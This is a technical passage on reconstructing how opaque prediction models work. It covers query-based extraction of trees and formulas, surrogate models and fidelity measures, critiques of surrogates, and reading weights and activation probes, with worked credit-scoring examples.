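Tramèr and colleagues adapted the search to decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions into end points called leaves. Each leaf has its own prediction and confidence value, so the investigator can usually tell from the output which leaf a case has reached. The investigator uses bisection on each field to find the values at which the case moves to a different leaf, then explores that leaf in the same way. The researchers recovered every path of a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves in 1,150 queries.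 The search can miss a split if the leaves on either side give the same output. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct outputs, and the basic search produced a copy that agreed with it on 86 per cent of random inputs. A version that left some fields blank did much better, because the service then stopped partway down the tree and returned the output for that point.

### Inputs that matter only together

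Every sweep starts from a baseline case, and its result may hold only near that case. In the first lender's formula, an extra 100 in monthly debt payments lowers the score by five points for an applicant who earns 4,000 a month and by ten points for one who earns 2,000. An investigator who swept debt for only one of these applicants would report that applicant's figure as if it applied to everyone.

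Sweeps can also miss an effect completely. Suppose the form also asks how much the applicant wants to borrow, and the software flags anyone who has been in the job for less than three months and wants more than 10,000. The investigator's baseline applicant has been in the job for two years and wants 5,000. Shortening the time in the job alone does not trigger the flag, because the loan is too small, and increasing the loan alone does not trigger it, because the applicant has been in the job too long. The investigator sees no change in either sweep and wrongly concludes that neither input affects the flag.

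Trying every combination of input values would find the rule, but d inputs with k values each have k^d combinations. At ten values each, that is 100 combinations for two inputs, 10,000 for four and 10 billion for ten. Testing ten inputs in pairs takes at most 4,500 queries, 100 for each of the 45 pairs, but can miss a rule that involves three inputs.

It often takes less work to repeat the sweeps from many baselines taken from real cases. If one applicant in ten is new to the job, 20 randomly chosen baselines have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one. Sweeping the loan amount from that applicant's baseline would reveal the flag, although this method will still miss rare combinations.

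### From flip points to a written rule

Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Why did you do that?*, proposed a method called RICE that turns the points where a model's output changes into a rule describing its logic. RICE does this by program synthesis, an automated search for a program that reproduces given examples.

They tested it on a small neural network that predicted whether a simulated car should stop or go. The network's inputs were three traffic lights, each on or off, and the distance to them, up to 100 metres. The training examples followed known rules, apart from 2 per cent random errors. The car should stop at red if it was less than 60 metres away, stop at amber if it was between 10 and 80 metres away, and otherwise go. The network was about 99 per cent accurate.

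For each colour, Paçacı and colleagues swept the distance in one-metre steps and kept the two ends of the sweep and the points on either side of each change in output. At red, the output changed between 59 and 60 metres. At amber, it changed between 8 and 9 metres and again between 78 and 79, so the network had learned slightly different cut-offs from the intended 10 and 80. At green, it never changed. This left 12 examples from about 300 queries.

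The synthesis program could not handle that many inputs at once, so Paçacı and colleagues gave it only the four examples for a red light. The first program it produced was to stop if the distance was below 0.6 (60 metres) and otherwise go, although their English version reverses the two actions by mistake. The program itself is right, and since the sweep showed no other flip at red, it agrees with the network at every distance they tried. But red was the easy case, and the amber rule would have been a better test because it has two cut-offs, which the network had learned imperfectly.

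A program can fit a handful of flip points and be wrong elsewhere. Paçacı and colleagues suggest comparing the program with the model on random inputs, which is a good check for any recovered rule. They also found that synthesis failed on networks with less than 90 per cent accuracy, probably because such networks flip in more places and no short program fits them. This is a serious limitation, since owners have most reason to investigate a model that performs badly.

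### An agent that searches for output changes

In *BlackBoxToBlueprint*, Rathore (2025) used reinforcement learning to look for flips without a fixed grid. A program, called an agent, repeatedly made small changes to an input and learned by trial and error, receiving a reward whenever the system's output changed. It trained for 20,000 steps on each of three toy systems that stood in for old, undocumented software. Rathore then ran the trained agent, collected the inputs from just before each output change, sorted them into four clusters and fitted a decision tree to them.

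| Toy system | True cut-offs | Splits in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| One input, two categories | 5.0 | 4.89, 4.92, 4.96 |
| Two inputs, output depends on both signs | 0 for each input | −1.29 and 1.18 for the first, −1.37 for the second |
| One input, separate score for a middle range | −2.0 and 2.0 | −2.08, 0.00, 2.06 |

Rathore reads these results as showing that the rules capture the systems' core logic. The splits at 4.96, −2.08 and 2.06 are close to real cut-offs. But the tree predicts which cluster an input belongs to, not what the system will output, so its splits mark borders between clusters, where the output need not change. This is why a system with one cut-off produced three splits, and why the third system's tree has a split at 0, where the output does not change. In the second system, the collected inputs lay along the two axes, and the clustering divided them into a central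 group and outlying ones. The splits near −1.3 and 1.2 separate those groups, so a specification that listed these splits as cut-offs would be wrong.

The agent's raw data were better than the tree. One recorded step went from 4.93 to 5.04 and changed the output, so a cut-off must lie between them. Fitting the tree to the system's outputs on both sides of each change would have given the rule more directly. Bisection would have found the first system's cut-off to within 0.01 in 11 queries, after two to check the ends of the range. An agent might be worthwhile for a system with many inputs and hard-to-find boundaries, but Rathore did not test such a system.

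### Working out the kind of model

Equation-solving and tree searches require the investigator to know or guess the model's type. *Cracking black-box models* tests whether queries can reveal it. The experiment used 275 models, one from each of 11 families (including decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines) for each of 25 data sets. For each model, the researchers generated 100 random inputs per input field and recorded the outputs. They then trained a surrogate from each of the 11 families on those outputs and used a second set of random inputs to find which surrogate agreed best with the original.

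Choosing the family of the best match was right about 31 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. A model trained to recognise families from the whole pattern of agreement scores was right 50.5 per cent of the time at best. Many mistakes were between similar families. For example, when given only labels, the simple method mistook 10 of the 25 decision trees for ensembles, which combine many models. In a smaller trial, increasing queries to 1,000 per field did not help, possibly because the surrogates all became good imitations and were harder to tell apart.

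A method that is wrong half the time can suggest what to try first, but its answer shouldn't go in a specification as a finding. Tramèr and colleagues describe a stronger approach they call extract-and-test. The investigator assumes each plausible form in turn, recovers a model on that assumption, and checks it against answers that weren't used to recover it. Tramèr's team used this to fill gaps in Amazon's documentation, including how the service handled missing inputs. It would also work for the first lender's blank job field.

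### Inputs that could never occur

*Cracking black-box models* uses random inputs partly because model families differ most in regions where there was little training data. Many random inputs describe impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. Sweeps that change one detail and leave related ones fixed also create impossible cases.

Whether queries need to describe realistic applicants depends on the model. A logistic model uses the same weights for every applicant, so a query with every input at zero gives the right intercept, even though it might describe a newborn with no income. A neural network or a large ensemble of trees can follow different patterns in different parts of the input space. Its output for an impossible applicant may depend on how fitting happened to fill a gap in the data, and a surrogate that matches that output may be no better at matching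 the model on real applicants.

Some odd inputs are still worth testing. Paçacı and colleagues point out that they could query their network just as easily with the red and green lights on together. A broken sensor could produce that input, so an owner would want to know what the car would do. In the lender's formula, an income of zero makes the debt ratio undefined, so the software must either reject the application or substitute a value. Whichever it does is part of the processing and belongs in the specification. Investigators should report results for realistic and impossible inputs separately, so that high agreement on one does not hide low agreement on the other.

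### Working within a query limit

The cost of queries is rarely an obstacle with simple models. Tramèr and colleagues' largest extraction of a model from Amazon took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents at 2016 prices. An owner may still restrict queries, for example because the system records each one as a real application or runs only once a night.

The best method changes when the model runs only once a night. The queries for a logistic model can all go in one batch, because none depends on the answer to another. Bisection needs each answer before the next query, so finding the second lender's cut-off could take ten nights. If the owner allows 24 queries a night, the investigator can space them evenly to narrow 550 possible values to 22 on the first night, then find the exact one on the second. This takes more queries than bisection but up to eight fewer nights.

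Choosing each query to test a specific guess also helps. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, asked the language model GPT-4o to work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations. With only random examples, its performance stopped improving after about ten, but it kept improving when it could choose its own queries. It did worse when it was given those same queries and answers as ready-made data, so part of the benefit came from testing its own guesses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, have since had a much newer model audit clinical prediction models through queries alone.

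### Random outputs and models that change

Some systems give different answers to the same input. Submitting a few inputs several times at the start will usually reveal this. Bisection is especially vulnerable because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and later queries cannot correct the error. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, a ten-step search has a 35 per cent chance of avoiding any error. Repeating the query five times at each step and taking the majority answer raises that to about 92 per cent, but requires 50 queries instead of 10.

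In practice, the answers may be most variable near the cut-off, where the search ends up. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes a procedure that varies the number of repeats. It keeps querying a point until the share of positive answers differs from one half by at least

2 × √(log(t / δ) / (2t))

where t is the number of answers so far and δ is the chance of error that the investigator will accept. With δ at 0.05, a point that gets 90 per cent positive answers needs about 95 repeats, and one that gets 70 per cent needs about 460. The procedure also queries points on either side of the middle, so that it can still halve the range if the middle happens to fall almost exactly on the cut-off.

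If the model changes during the study, the investigator can miscalculate its weights. In the logistic example, suppose the owner updates the model between the two queries and the intercept moves from −2 to −1.7. The second query then gives log-odds of −0.9. The first weight is 0.8 both before and after the update, but the investigator calculates 1.1 and cannot detect the mistake from the two answers alone.

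To detect changes in the model, the investigator should submit a fixed set of control inputs at the beginning and end of every session. If the controls' outputs differ between sessions but not when repeated within one, the model has probably changed, and the investigator should not combine answers from before and after the change. Where the model returns only labels, controls close to known cut-offs are the most useful because a small change in the model can flip their labels. Controls may not reveal a change that affects only other kinds of case, so the investigator should also ask the owner about updates and record the date and time of every query.

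The queries themselves may alter the outputs. A fraud model that counts recent applications under one name could return a higher fraud score each time the investigator submits the same test applicant. Repeating the first query at the end of a sweep is a simple way to check for this, and using a new name for each query may avoid it.

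## Fitting a readable surrogate and measuring its fidelity

Whether investigators use past scores or choose their own queries, they end up with a list of inputs and the model's outputs. An owner cannot see how the model works from such a list, even one with 100,000 cases, so investigators usually summarise it by fitting a surrogate.

To build a surrogate, the investigator chooses a set of inputs, collects the opaque model's outputs for them, and fits a readable model to those outputs. The investigator then compares the two models on fresh inputs, because a flexible surrogate can memorise the cases it was fitted to. Inputs can be real cases, real cases with small random changes, or random values, and the choice affects both the surrogate and its fidelity score.

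A surrogate that copies the model more closely usually has to be more complicated. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of statistical methods that adapt to context, expresses the trade-off as an objective to minimise:

mismatch(g; U) + λ × complexity(g)

Here g is a candidate surrogate and U is the set of inputs on which it should match the model. Complexity might be the depth of a tree or the number of rules, and λ sets how much mismatch the investigator will accept for a simpler result. The review suggests R² for the first term, but R² rises as the match improves, so it would need a minus sign. Suppose a tree with 5 leaves disagrees with the model in 6 per cent of cases, and a tree with 20 leaves disagrees in 4 per cent. If λ is 0.001 per leaf, the totals are 0.065 and 0.060, so the investigator would choose the larger tree. If λ is 0.002, they are 0.070 and 0.080, so the investigator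 would choose the smaller one. The opaque model does not determine λ, so the investigator should try several values and report the one chosen.

An investigator can also set limits in advance on the number of queries and the rate of disagreement with the model. Zhou, Alufaisan and Kantarcioglu, in *Data Mining with Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), looked for the simplest tree within both limits. They chose queries whose answers were uncertain but unlikely to require another branch in the tree. On data about forged banknotes, fewer than 70 queries produced trees that agreed with the opaque models more than 90 per cent of the time.

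### Decision trees grown with extra queries

An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data as the tree grows. If 1,000 records pass through four levels of even splits, each branch has only about 62 left, and the program must choose the next split from those. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, solved this problem in the mid-1990s with an algorithm called TREPAN. At each branch, TREPAN generates new cases that meet the conditions leading to it and queries the network for their outputs, so that it has at least 1,000 cases to consider before every split. But it draws the value of each feature separately, so it ignores correlations between features and can generate unlikely combinations.

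TREPAN next expands the branch n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree matches the network. A branch with 30 per cent of cases and 90 per cent fidelity has a value of 0.03. A branch with 2 per cent of cases and no correct answers at all has a value of 0.02, so it has to wait. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 splits to keep the trees readable, and a tree with such a limit may never reach a small group that the network treats differently.

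A split in TREPAN can require at least m of n conditions, such as at least two of a debt ratio above 0.4, a missed payment, and less than a year in the job. An ordinary tree needs several splits to express this. On four data sets, the extracted trees agreed with the networks on 85.7 to 95.9 per cent of test cases. They also predicted the true answers better than two standard kinds of tree trained directly on the data. For heart disease, TREPAN's accuracy was 81.8 per cent, compared with 71.0 and 74.6 for the standard trees and 84.5 for the networks.

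A tree gives every case in a leaf the same output, so it turns a slope into steps. With 15 splits it has 16 leaves and can produce at most 16 different scores, which is too few for the invented lender's formula. A tree that splits separately on debt and income also needs many small steps to imitate a cut-off on the lender's ratio of debt to income. Adding the ratio as an input solves this, but the investigator has to think of it.

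### Why trees change with the sample

A tree program picks the best split at the top, then the best split within each branch, and never revises earlier choices. If two inputs give almost equally good splits at the top, a slightly different sample can change which one the program picks, and so change all the splits below.

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) measured how many queries it takes for a surrogate tree to keep the same structure when it is rebuilt from new queries. They trained a random forest on 1,000 simulated cases and built a five-level surrogate tree for it 100 times, using new queries each time. At each split, their program added queries until a statistical test indicated that another sample would probably lead to the same choice, or until it reached a limit. With a limit of a million queries per split, all 100 trees had the same structure, but with limits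 of 10,000 and 100,000 the structures varied. The trees agreed with the forest about 95 per cent of the time on average, and raising the limit hardly changed that, so the fidelity scores did not reveal that the tree's structure depended on the sample.

In a more realistic test, they built a single decision tree to approximate a forest that diagnosed severe depression from 88 questions, using data on 836 patients. Even with up to 500,000 queries per split, the most common tree appeared in only 86 of 100 attempts. That tree needed at most five questions per patient and matched the forest about 90 per cent of the time.

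Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended the test to any kind of surrogate. It compares the average losses, or mismatches, of the best candidate and a competitor on the same queries. To keep the chance that a new sample reverses their order below α, the number of queries must exceed

n = 2z²σ² / d²

where d is the difference in average loss, σ² is the variance of the case-by-case difference, and z is the normal-distribution value for α (1.645 for 5 per cent). Suppose that surrogate A alone is wrong in 3 per cent of cases and surrogate B alone in 4 per cent. Then d is 0.01, σ² is about 0.07, and the investigator needs roughly 3,800 queries. If d were 0.001 with the same variance, the number would be about 380,000. With more than two candidates, the chances of each competitor winning have to add up to less than α.

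Zhou, Xu and Hooker treat two trees as the same if they split on the same inputs at the same positions in the tree, even when the cut-offs differ. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) measures the stability of the tree's structure separately from the stability of its cut-offs. This is useful for a recovered specification because an owner may care more about whether the model uses age than about whether the cut-off is 24 or 25. An investigator who cannot run hundreds of thousands of queries can still build the tree several times from different samples and report only the splits that recur.

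### Additive models

Additive surrogates, which *Distill-and-Compare* uses, represent slopes better than trees do. But they cannot express a rule that depends on two inputs together unless the investigator includes a term for the pair.

An additive surrogate misrepresents the lender's flag for applicants who have been in their job for less than three months and want to borrow more than 10,000. If 10 per cent of applicants are new to the job, 20 per cent want a large loan, and the two are unrelated, the software flags 2 per cent. The best-fitting additive model gives an applicant with both characteristics a value of 0.28, where 1 means flagged. An applicant who is only new to the job gets 0.18, and one who only wants a large loan gets 0.08. The surrogate wrongly suggests that each characteristic is slightly risky in itself. If the investigator counts values above 0.5 as flags, the surrogate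 flags no one.

A pair term fixes this example but would not capture a rule that combines three inputs. Ten inputs form 120 possible triples, and a model with a term for each would no longer be readable.

### Regression on grouped values

Insurers often have to explain their prices to a regulator, and many use regression models that fit in a table. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, developed a procedure called maidrr that uses an opaque model to build such a table. It begins with each input's partial dependence, which is the average output when the investigator gives every case the same value v for that input and leaves the other inputs alone:

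f̄ⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, other inputs of case i)

For the lender's score, the partial dependence of months in the job rises by half a point a month up to 60 and then stays flat. maidrr groups values with similar partial dependence by minimising

Σ_q w_q (z_q − z̃_q)² + λ log(k)

Here z_q is the partial dependence at the input's qth value, z̃_q is the average for that value's group, w_q is the share of cases with that value, and k is the number of groups. All values above 60 months would fall into one group, because dividing them would add to the penalty without improving the match. If all of an input's values end up in one group, maidrr drops the input. maidrr then searches for strongly interacting pairs among the remaining inputs, groups their combinations of values in the same way, and fits a regression to the groups.

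Henckaerts and colleagues compared maidrr with a linear surrogate and a decision tree of at most four levels on six sets of motor insurance policies. For each set, the opaque model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the predictions of many small trees, here to predict the number of claims. The table shows R², the share of variation in the opaque model's predictions that each surrogate reproduced.

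| Policies | maidrr | Straight-line | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Belgian | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| French (freMPL) | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| French (freMTPL) | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Norwegian | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Pricing game | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The results are easy to read. In the Norwegian model, the baseline is 0.09 claims a year. A policy limit of 8,000 kilometres multiplies that by 0.47, and being a young driver multiplies it by 1.09.

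However, maidrr fits its final regression to the actual claims and uses the opaque model only to choose the groups and interactions. Even so, it usually matched the opaque model's predictions better than the two surrogates trained to copy them, probably because its form allows both nonlinear effects and interactions. Fitting to actual claims suits Henckaerts and colleagues' aim of replacing the opaque model with a readable one. It is a drawback for recovery, because the regression will tend to correct the opaque model's errors and so hide them. An investigator can avoid this by keeping the groups but fitting the regression to the opaque model's predictions. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) reports that surrogates built with the maidrr workflow predicted claims better than benchmark regressions on Australian, Belgian and French data, but this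 is evidence of accuracy rather than fidelity.

Grouping loses any differences within a group, and averaging can hide an input's effect altogether. Suppose a model adds 10 points for long tenure among homeowners and deducts 10 among an equal number of tenants. The partial dependence on tenure is flat, so maidrr drops tenure. Because maidrr searches for interactions only among the inputs it has kept, it misses the interaction between tenure and home ownership.

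### Local surrogates around one case

If no simple model fits everywhere, the investigator can fit one around a single case, such as an applicant who wants to know why the lender declined the loan. LIME, a widely used method, generates variations on the case, collects the original model's output for each, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to the variations closest to the case. The linear model's coefficients describe how the output changes near that case and may be wrong elsewhere.

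They can also be wrong for the case itself. For example, if an applicant has been in the job for exactly 60 months, each month fewer would lower the score by half a point, but extra months would make no difference. A straight line fitted evenly on both sides has a slope of a quarter of a point per month, which is too shallow below 60 months and too steep above.

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) replaced the straight line with a sum of hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a chosen point and rise steadily on the other. One hinge at 60 would describe the lender's cap exactly. They also drew the variations from close to the case, as an earlier method called LEMON does, instead of drawing them widely and giving distant ones less weight. In tests on five data sets, with three kinds of opaque model and six neighbourhood sizes, the typical error was on average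 65 per cent lower than LIME's and 32 per cent lower than LEMON's. Much of the improvement over LIME came from sampling close to the case, because LEMON, which still fits a straight line, had an error 47 per cent lower than LIME's.

The size of the neighbourhood mattered even more. On wine data, with a simple probability model as the target, the new method's typical error was 0.003 in the smallest neighbourhood and 0.245 at LIME's default size. Since the outputs were probabilities between 0 and 1, the surrogate was almost exact in the smallest neighbourhood and poor at the default size. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends that investigators report how they defined the neighbourhood, the share of cases with an acceptable local fit, and where local and global surrogates disagree.

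### Measures of fidelity

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorts their measures into 41 groups, but finds no consensus on which measures to use. Three simple measures cover most surrogates. In the formulas, f is the opaque model, g is the surrogate, and μ is the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each kind of case appears in the comparison.

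The agreement rate applies to categories, such as approve and decline, or to scores that have to match exactly:

A = P(g(x) = f(x)), for x drawn from μ

R² applies to numerical outputs. It is negative if the surrogate does worse than always giving the model's average output:

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)), for x drawn from μ

Local squared error uses a distribution μ(x₀) concentrated around a single case x₀:

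D = E[(g(x) − f(x))²], for x drawn from μ(x₀)

All three are averages over a distribution, so they can change even if neither model does. A surrogate that matches the lender's model on existing customers, most of whom have been in their jobs for years, may match it poorly on new applicants who have just started work. A specification should therefore state which data the fidelity was measured on, for example that the surrogate agreed with the model on 96 per cent of 5,000 applications received in 2025.

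### Two high scores that mislead

Suppose that 2 per cent of the lender's applicants leave the job field blank. The investigator does not know that the software replaces a blank with 24 months, so the surrogate treats a blank as zero but is otherwise perfect. It gives the right score to 98 per cent of applicants and is 12 points off for everyone who left the field blank. The fault is even harder to see in R². The average squared error is 0.02 × 12², or 2.88, so if the scores have a standard deviation of 50, R² is 1 − 2.88/2,500, or about 0.999.

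Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, gives the general formula. If the inputs fall into separate regions A₁ to A_K, then

D = Σₖ μ(Aₖ) × Dₖ

where μ(Aₖ) is the share of inputs in region k and Dₖ is the squared error there. A small region contributes little however large its error, so investigators should report errors separately for blank fields, extreme values, cases near cut-offs and any groups that the owner or the law treats as important. They may need to generate extra test cases for rare groups, since 500 random applications would include only about ten blanks.

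Now suppose that an insurer's model refuses 5 per cent of applicants. A "surrogate" that always answers "accept" agrees with the model 95 per cent of the time without reproducing a single refusal. Burger's remedy is to compare the surrogate with a reference r, such as a constant answer:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

If a refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, the squared error equals the rate of disagreement. Always accepting has an error of 0.05 and, when used as the reference, a skill of zero. A surrogate with 97 per cent agreement has an error of 0.03 and a skill of 1 − 0.03/0.05, or 0.4. It might identify three in five of the model's refusals and wrongly refuse about one applicant in 100, so the investigator should report those two rates as well.

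Burger also tested how much an average can hide in practice. The opaque model was a small neural network that separated two crescent-shaped groups of points. Burger chose 50 points at which the network was almost undecided, fitted a local surrogate around each, and tested each surrogate on 4,500 new points.

| Distance from the chosen point | Share of test points | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
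| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| More than 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogates did worst near the points they were meant to explain, but the overall figures didn't show this because most test points were far from those points. Burger chose a wide neighbourhood and points on a curved boundary, which is hard to match with a straight one, so errors may be smaller in other cases.

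### Whether the perturbed inputs are possible

Burger's other experiments examined the artificial inputs that local surrogates often depend on. Burger added random noise to real records, using five numerical columns from a US census data set, and checked whether the results were physically possible. About 73 per cent were not, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses, which the data set records as zero or more. Most people have zero for both, and noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three quarters of cases. Preserving the correlations between columns did not help, but resampling similar real records produced no impossible cases.

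The share of physically impossible inputs depends heavily on the columns. In a test of LIME's own generator on six columns that excluded capital gains and losses, it was only 0.2 per cent.

Burger then fitted local surrogates to a random forest around each of 250 people and varied how the artificial inputs were generated. Shuffling each column separately, which breaks the links between columns, changed the most important input for 20 per cent of people, compared with 8 per cent when Burger only drew a new sample. The squared error on real neighbouring records barely changed, from 0.0064 to 0.0066. With LIME's own generator, the most important input changed for 90 per cent of people and the error rose to 0.017. Measuring fidelity on real cases could therefore reveal the larger change in method but not the smaller one, even though both altered the explanations.

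### High fidelity with the advantage left out

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, asked whether a surrogate that closely copies a neural network also keeps what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh's linearity score is the R² between a network's predictions and those of the straight-line surrogate that best imitates it. On medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. The network explained 87 per cent of the variation in real costs, and a straight-line model trained directly on those costs explained 78 per cent. The surrogate explained only 67 per cent, so it lost all of the network's advantage over the simpler model despite imitating the network closely.

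The size of that loss is surprising. If both straight-line models were exact least-squares fits to the same records Eshbaugh tested them on, a linear function of the inputs would have to account for about 85 per cent of the network's squared error, and a simple correction could remove that share. Differences between the training and test records, or a poorly trained network, may explain part of the result.

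A second experiment used California house prices and trained the models on areas in the middle 80 per cent of incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 both there and in the richest tenth, but 0.29 in the poorest tenth. The surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.20 higher than the network's in the middle group but 0.09 lower in the richest tenth, because the network had become much less accurate there. An owner who plans to use the surrogate for predictions should therefore test its accuracy separately from its linearity score. The 8 per cent of variation missing from the insurance surrogate matters more for recovery. It may be the reason the owner chose a neural network, so the specification should describe where the two models differ.

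### Different weights with the same fit

When two inputs always match in the data, as with the reminder letters and missed payments, a surrogate's weights for them are undetermined. If a model's output equals its first input, and the second input always equals the first, any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The complexity penalty may then determine the weights. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours (0.5, 0.5), which has a sum of 0.5, over (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each have a sum of 1. A penalty on the number of inputs leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) tied, and the result may depend on the order of the columns. In either case, the specification would present an effect of the fitting method as a fact about the model.

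A query outside the data shows how the model weights the two inputs. If the investigator submits 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the surrogates with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) predict 1, 0 and 0.5. The model returns 1, so only the first surrogate matches. If the investigator can't run such a query, the specification should list both inputs as candidates. If the inputs are monthly and annual income, the ambiguity may affect nobody until someone changes how the software fills in one of them.

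This suggests testing fidelity more strictly by comparing how the two models respond to the same change. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven language models in *Surrogate Fidelity*, to see whether researchers could study an open model in place of a closed one. The open models are not readable surrogates, but the test works for any pair of models. They gave the models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change. The median squared correlation between two models was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences.

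Some of the agreement on answers arose because both models were often right. For one pair, the squared correlation was 0.66 overall, but when the questions were split by correct answer, it was 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. The gap between agreement on answers and agreement on effects narrowed when Chlenski and colleagues took the correct answer into account, and it reversed for questions that both models got right. A surrogate for a credit model could likewise appear more faithful if both models easily recognise the safest and riskiest applicants, so the investigator should also check agreement among applicants with similar scores.

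### Rudin's objection and a reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining opaque models with surrogates. A completely faithful surrogate, Rudin argues, would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and people cannot trust any of them without knowing which. A surrogate also gives the owner two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

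Rudin's more basic objection is that a surrogate can give the same outputs for different reasons. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because those two factors are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could match a model's predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant given that rule as an explanation would be misled about how the model reached its prediction. Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" and recommends using readable models from the start. A model with three rules about age and past crimes, for example, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

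The argument about perfect fidelity is strongest for models that are opaque because they are complex. If a simple rule is secret or its documentation is lost, a readable surrogate can match it exactly, as Tan and colleagues' did for the stop-and-frisk formula. The argument about different reasons applies to both kinds of model, but an investigator with query access can test whether a model uses race by changing race alone and seeing whether the output changes. Replacing the model, as Rudin recommends, may be the best choice for future decisions, but it does not help an owner explain why the old model declined someone last year.

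Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defends very simple surrogates by comparing them to the toy models scientists use, such as Boyle's law for gases. A toy model leaves out or distorts much of what it describes but can still help people understand it. For Páez, people understand an opaque model if they can use it successfully and work out what it would do with different inputs. To provide this understanding, a surrogate must approximate the model reasonably well, and tests must show that users can interpret it. Páez's main example is a decision tree extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. In a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating one type of explanation included user tests.

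Páez accepts that many different surrogates can fit equally well and that none is guaranteed to use the same features as the model, so the reply does not refute Rudin's point about reasons. Páez argues that a surrogate can still be useful, depending on what people do with it. A hospital that wants to know roughly which patients a model rates as high risk can use a tree that matches the model on similar patients. Páez also suggests that patients could use the tree to decide which habits to change. That use requires much more of the tree, because if it relies on a proxy, a patient could change the proxy and remain in the high-risk group. Before anyone uses a surrogate for such advice, the investigator should change the relevant inputs one at a time in both the surrogate and the original model and check that the outputs move together.

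## Reading weights and internal activations

If the model's own file survives, the investigator may not need a surrogate. A linear model's file lists its weights, and a small decision tree's file lists its questions and the answer at each leaf, so an investigator can read either directly. But the file may not name the inputs or show how the software codes them. Suppose the invented lender's file gives the weight for missed payments as −0.4, although the original formula used −0.5. The weights differ because the software first subtracts the average number of missed payments and divides by the standard deviation, 0.8, and −0.4 / 0.8 is −0.5. An investigator who did not know about the rescaling would report a penalty of 20 points per missed payment instead of 25. One who had the columns in the wrong order would attach the penalty to the wrong input. Old score records help with both problems,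 because the investigator can try each plausible order and coding until the file reproduces the recorded scores.

Order and coding are not enough to make sense of a neural network. Each hidden unit combines all the inputs and the output combines all the units, so no single weight corresponds to a rule. Different weights can also produce exactly the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the function unchanged. If the units use tanh, reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves it unchanged, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A network with one layer of eight tanh units therefore has about ten million equivalent versions (8! × 2⁸).

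### Training a representation probe

Investigators often study a network's activations instead of its weights. In the earlier example of a lender that has switched to a network, suppose an investigator wants to know whether the activations indicate that an applicant is under 25. The investigator uses dates of birth from identity checks to find 2,500 past applicants under 25 and 2,500 aged 25 or over, then runs their applications through the network. The investigator records each applicant's activations at one layer and labels them by age group. A small classifier, called a probe, is then trained on the labeled activations of 4,000 applicants and tested on those of the other 1,000.

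The simplest probe is a logistic model with activations as its inputs:

P(under 25) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. To predict a number, such as age in years, the investigator would use w·h + b on its own.

Because the two groups are equal in size, guessing would be right half the time. In an ordinary sample with few applicants under 25, the investigator would have to compare the probe with one that always predicted "no", for the same reason as with the insurer's surrogate that always accepted. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the insides of AI models, a probe may do badly because the information is absent or because the probe is too simple to extract it.

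A probe with hidden layers of its own can extract more, but it can also memorise its training examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted 591 probes that fitted their training data well. Only 165 worked on new examples, and the other 426 failed almost completely.

### Control tasks

A probe can also pass the held-out test by learning the property itself, using activations that merely identify the input. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In their language experiments, each word got a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network had no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that predicted them must have memorised which word had which label. The measure they introduced is

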